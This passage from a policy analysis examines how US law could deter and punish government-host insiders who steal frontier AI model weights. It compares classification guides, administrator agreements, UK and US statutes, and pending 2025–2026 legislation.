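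A severe penalty can give a blackmailer leverage. Suppose a foreign agent persuades an administrator to hand over a harmless configuration file, then threatens to report it unless the administrator also hands over the weights. The longer the sentence for the first offense, the more frightening the threat. A confidential way to report the approach, with lenient treatment for people who come forward early, would help more than a higher maximum sentence.

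People often have several motives at once. An angry administrator with debts may act only if motivated by both anger and money, so a penalty that cancels out the profit could still deter them.

### When the buyer can outbid the law

A frontier model may be worth so much that no realistic penalty would deter an insider from selling it. The Soviet Union paid CIA officer Aldrich Ames $50,000 for his first secrets and later promised him $2 million, according to *Psychology of Espionage* (2017), an article in a CIA journal. Ames was sentenced to life in prison. A buyer that would otherwise spend $1 billion on developing a model could offer an administrator $10 million and save 99% of the cost.

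Suppose the administrator would accept a year in prison for $300,000 and values the lost career at $1 million. A ten-year sentence then costs $4 million in total. If the government catches the administrator, it also confiscates the $10 million. With p as the chance of getting caught, the theft is worth it on average when:

(1 − p) × $10 million > p × $4 million

The expected gain exceeds the expected loss for any chance of being caught below about 71%. At a 20% chance, the expected gain is $8 million and the expected loss is only $0.8 million. A 40-year sentence would raise the total cost to $13 million and lower the break-even chance to about 43%. Severity therefore matters when the price is high, but only if hosts catch insiders often enough, and the slow cases suggest that many hosts may not.

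A foreign state can also protect the thief. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency, left the country with a huge number of classified documents in 2013. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but he has lived in Russia ever since and became a Russian citizen in 2022. A thief who reaches such a country before anyone notices the theft faces exile instead of prison. Exile might do little to deter someone who has $10 million and no close family in the United States.

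Still, the administrator has to trust that the buyer will pay, that the money will stay hidden and that the promise of refuge is genuine. Laatsch offered military intelligence in exchange for possible citizenship abroad (SC Media's *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt*). The FBI had received a tip, and the foreign official he thought he was dealing with was an undercover agent. Anyone who tries to sell weights faces the same risk, even if the host never noticed the copying in its server logs.

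## Can theft by host staff be punished severely without shutting the developer out?

Yes, because a law can punish the disclosure of a file with prison even if the file isn't classified. Under federal law, tax officials and their contractors can go to prison for disclosing a tax return, but the taxpayer can still read the return, show it to an accountant or publish it. Congress could protect frontier weights the same way. Until it does, the best option is probably a written classification guide that leaves the base weights unclassified, classifies what the agency's data added, and lets the host warn the developer about a theft.

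### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Penalty for taking the base weights | Developer's access | Cost | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify only the adapter | As now: 10 years for a sale, 15 for helping a foreign government, perhaps nothing for a leak on principle | Keeps the base weights; needs clearances for the adapter | Low | Fairly good, though no public rule covers weights |
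| Write a classification guide before deployment | As now, with better evidence of what the thief knew | The same, plus any facts the guide leaves unclassified | Some staff time | Good, but the agency can change the guide |
| Have each administrator sign an agreement the developer can enforce | Adds a civil claim | No change | Low for contractors' staff, higher for federal employees | Good against people who signed |
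| Classify the whole model and clear the developer's staff | 10 years for willful disclosure; life for helping a foreign government | Cleared staff only, in approved places | High | Good for merged weights, poor for commercial base weights |
| Create a federal offense for stealing frontier weights | Whatever Congress chooses, with no need to prove a motive | No change | An act of Congress | Good once courts have interpreted it |

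Keeping the agency's changes in an adapter is the least burdensome way to stop classification from spreading to the developer's product. The main drawback is that full fine-tuning often works better when the model has a lot to learn. Using an adapter also does nothing to address leaks by people who have no buyer or foreign sponsor, which is where current law is weakest.

### A guide written before deployment

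Only an official with original classification authority can approve a classification guide, so the developer can't be a joint author in the legal sense. But it can comment on a draft, and its engineers are the best people to explain what each file contains. For a model on a Secret network, the guide could have four entries:

- The base weights are unclassified. The guide gives their hash so that staff can identify them.
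- Adapters and merged weights take the level of the agency's training data. So does any file that someone makes by subtracting the base weights from a merged model.
- The fact that someone copied the base weights without permission is unclassified, along with the time and size of the transfer.
- Staff treat weights of unknown origin as Secret until someone identifies them.

The entry on copying would help the developer most. It would let the host warn the developer about a suspicious transfer the same day, without saying which missions used the model. Otherwise, a security officer who found the transfer might treat everything about the incident as Secret. To reduce the risk that a warning would reveal how good its monitoring is, an agency could tell only a few named people at the company, under a duty of confidentiality.

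A guide would also help prosecutors with file (b), the weights trained on Secret reports, because an administrator who had read the guide and seen the file's label could hardly claim to have mistaken the file for the commercial model.

But the developer couldn't enforce the guide, and the agency could rewrite it after delivery. A careful developer would therefore also ask for contract terms, such as notice before any change to the guide and a fixed payment if an official later classifies its base weights.

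### An agreement with each administrator

Host staff already sign nondisclosure agreements, but usually with the government or their employer. A one-page addition could let the developer enforce the agreement too. It could also give the developer any money the signer makes from the weights, just as the government's form gives the government any money the signer makes from classified information.

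The developer still couldn't collect much from someone on an ordinary salary. The agreement would be more useful as evidence that the administrator knew the files were secret and that the developer took reasonable measures to protect them.

Contractors could make signing a condition of the job, but agencies may refuse to let civil servants and service members take on personal liability to a vendor. An intelligence agency may also not want to give a company a list of its administrators. In that case, the host could keep the signed forms and release one only after a theft.

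Any such agreement needs an exception for whistleblowers. Federal procurement rules bar contractors from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators. The agreement should cover copying and disclosing the weights, but leave the administrator free to report how the agency uses them.

### Classifying the whole model

Classifying everything allows the heaviest penalties available today. It suits a model that an agency commissions for secret work, because the developer can assign a cleared team from the start and has no public version to lose. The developer of a commercial model would have to run its ordinary business under secrecy rules and without nearly all of its foreign engineers.

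Safety research would also become harder. Outside researchers who test models for dangerous behavior would need clearances and a sponsor, and the agency might classify their findings. Hardly anyone outside a company sees its private weights now, but many people can test the public service that runs on them.

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Both objected to secret rules, which the public has a much better claim to see than a company's weights. Still, the same concern about accountability would apply if an agency classified a model and then used that status to withhold the model's safety tests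 from Congress or outside experts.

### Models for a new offense

Section 2 of the UK's *National Security Act 2023* makes it a national security crime to take trade secrets for a foreign power. It is one of three espionage offenses in the Act, which replaced laws dating back to 1911, according to the Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023). Prosecutors must prove that:

- The person obtained, copied, recorded, kept, disclosed or gave access to a trade secret.
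- The person had no authority to do so, and knew this or should have known it.
- The person acted for a foreign power and knew or should have known it, or intended to benefit one.

The *National Security Act 2023* sets a maximum sentence of 14 years, and its definition of a trade secret favors developers more than the American one does. The information must be of a kind that people could reasonably be expected to take measures to protect, "whether or not it is actually subject to such measures", so showing that the host was careless does not help a defendant.

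Even so, copying this offense into American law would add little. The US crime of economic espionage already covers theft for a foreign government and carries a slightly higher maximum sentence, 15 years. The British offense doesn't cover a sale to a domestic rival, or a public leak by someone who has no wish to help a foreign power. The espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, might also have failed under the British law. The judge found no evidence tying his Chinese colleagues to their government, and British prosecutors would also have had to prove a link to a foreign power or an intent to benefit one.

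The UK's heaviest espionage penalty, life in prison, is for a separate offense in section 1 of the *National Security Act 2023*. It covers "protected information", meaning information that people restrict, or could be expected to restrict, to protect the country's safety or interests. The information doesn't have to be formally classified, so British prosecutors could at least try to apply the offense to base weights on a military network. They would also have to prove that the person's purpose was harmful to the UK and that the person knew or should have known this.

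American law has closer models, because Congress has often written a crime for one kind of information.

| Law | What it protects | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 U.S.C. 7213 | Tax returns | A federal employee, or a tax contractor's employee, willfully disclosed one without authority | 5 years |
| 13 U.S.C. 214 | Census answers | A person sworn to protect them disclosed them without authority | 5 years |
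| 50 U.S.C. 3121 | Identities of covert agents | A person with authorized access to classified information about the agent intentionally revealed the identity, knowing that the government was hiding it | 15 years |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Restricted Data on nuclear weapons | The person disclosed it with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that it would have that effect | Life with intent; 10 years with reason to believe |

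The tax law is the best fit for weights. It applies to people who hold someone else's information because of their jobs, including contractors' staff, whatever their motive. Charles Littlejohn, who worked for a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service, gave Donald Trump's tax returns to *The New York Times* and those of thousands of other wealthy people to ProPublica. He had no buyer or foreign sponsor. He pleaded guilty to one count, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum.

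The tax code also lets a taxpayer sue the government when a federal employee unlawfully discloses a return, with damages of at least $1,000 for each disclosure. A similar right would matter a lot to developers, who can currently bring few suits against the government over stolen weights. The host can also lose business. The Treasury Department canceled its contracts with Littlejohn's former employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, in January 2026.

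Congress could model an offense on the tax law, covering anyone who has access to designated weights through work for a federal agency or its contractors and knowingly copies or discloses them without authority. It could set a maximum of five years in prison for copying or keeping the weights and ten for disclosing them. These numbers are illustrative, but ten years would match the maximum for trade-secret theft and the main Espionage Act offenses.

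Three limits on the offense would answer most of the likely objections. If it covered only host insiders, a researcher who studied a model after someone else leaked it would not be a criminal. Trade-secret law would still cover a company that knowingly bought the weights. If the offense covered only the weights, not documents about them, it would rarely affect whistleblowers, because evidence of illegal use is usually in logs and memos. If it exempted weights the developer has published, it wouldn't punish people for copying open models.

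Congress would also have to decide which weights the law would cover. A fixed threshold for training compute could miss efficient new models. Officials could instead designate each model and have the host label the files, which would also give administrators fair warning.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed

None of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026 described here would create such an offense or decide whether weights are classified. Most would require better security or faster reports.

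The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, goes furthest on security. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write physical and cyber security standards for AI. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists insider threats among the risks the standards must address, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* confirms that the standards will cover model weights. The Pentagon must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

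Lawfare explains that the standards will become contract requirements through the Pentagon's procurement rules. Those rules generally don't apply to other transaction agreements, such as the 2025 frontier AI awards, so the Pentagon may have to add the standards to each agreement separately.

The standards could also lead to heavier penalties if they required technical barriers around the weights, such as a lock that takes two people to open. An administrator who got around the lock could face up to five years in prison for computer fraud, whatever the motive.

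The same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft. Such guidance can improve a company's defenses, but it adds no penalty for theft.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, deals with weights most directly. The bill would have contracts require companies that develop or provide frontier models to report any theft of weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. The companies would also have to report a foreign adversary's attempts to access a model through insiders.

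The reporting section would help the developer less than it first appears. A developer that can't see into the classified network wouldn't know of a theft to report, and a company that only runs the servers may not count as one that "develops or provides" the model. If the Pentagon discovered a theft, it would have seven days to notify Congress, but the section doesn't require anyone to tell the developer. Adding the developer to the list of recipients would be a small change and would probably help it more than the rest of the section.

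Proposals for the fiscal year 2027 defense act are milder:

- Representative Ronny Jackson's amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Pentagon issue guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual activity. It covers contractors that operate AI systems, so it would include many hosts. But the guidance would be voluntary, and the amendment has no penalties.
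- Another amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems. It would also have officials study a central, highly secure project, led by the department, to develop artificial general intelligence.
- The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". It also calls for prototypes of secure AI data centers.

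In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill the full House had passed with one that had only cleared a Senate committee.

Of these proposals, the study of a central project comes closest to the idea that the government should treat frontier weights as state secrets. If the government paid for the model and ran the laboratory, it could classify the weights without any dispute over who owned or controlled them. That would settle the legal question for the project's model, but not for the commercial models that agencies already use.

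The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, so it can't create a criminal penalty for host staff who steal weights.

### Dependence on vendors

Officials may resist giving developers more rights because they don't want a vendor to have power over military systems. The Army licenses the Maven Smart System from Palantir, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that such outsourcing discourages the military from building its own skills. A June 2026 presidential memorandum tells agencies to bring in models from several vendors. It also tells them to make sure no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

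Warning a developer that someone copied its files is compatible with that policy, because the warning doesn't let the developer switch off the model or change its answers. The White House fact sheet offers companies partnerships to secure advanced AI against global threats. An agreement to share theft warnings could be one of them, though the fact sheet doesn't mention weights or insiders.

The conflict over data rights is more serious. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the 2026 defense act calls for model contract terms that would make intelligence agencies less dependent on proprietary information. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary* includes a plan to make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. If such measures let agencies pass weights freely between contractors, more administrators could steal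 them, and the developer might find it harder to prove it had kept them secret.

A license could let the agency replace its host, such as Palantir or Amazon, while keeping the weights a trade secret. For example, it could allow the agency to move the weights to any cleared contractor that accepts the same security terms and whose administrators sign the same agreement. The developer would get notice of the move but could not veto it.

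### The administrator's two files

If the agency in the running example had adopted both the guide and the new offense, only the offense would change the maximum sentence for taking file (a), the base weights.

| What the administrator does with file (a) | Likely maximum now | With the new offense |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in a drawer | Perhaps none for a contractor's employee | 5 years |
| Posts it online on principle | Uncertain, perhaps none | 10 years |
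| Sells it to an American rival | 10 years | 10 years |
| Gives it to a foreign government | 15 years, or 20 if the transfer needed an export license | The same |

The new offense matters most for the two cases in which nobody pays. Existing law already covers the sale and the gift fairly well, and longer prison sentences for those two would add little deterrence unless hosts also caught more thieves.

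The guide would help the developer after a theft. If the host's software flagged a two-terabyte transfer on Monday night, the security officer could tell the developer on Tuesday. The developer could then watch for the model online and compare any sample with its own files. If it learned where the drive holding the copy was, it could ask a court to order the drive seized. Without the guide, the developer might not learn of the theft until someone offered the weights for sale.

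For file (b), the guide would encourage the agency to train a separate adapter instead of changing the whole model. The Espionage Act's penalties would still apply to the adapter, but the Secret file would no longer contain the developer's product.

Keeping the files separate would also make a trial easier. Prosecutors could prove the theft of the base weights in open court with a hash, the transfer records and a witness from the developer, without showing the jury the adapter. If the judge ruled that the defense was entitled to classified evidence about the adapter, the government could drop the charge over the adapter and still seek up to ten years in prison for disclosing the base weights.
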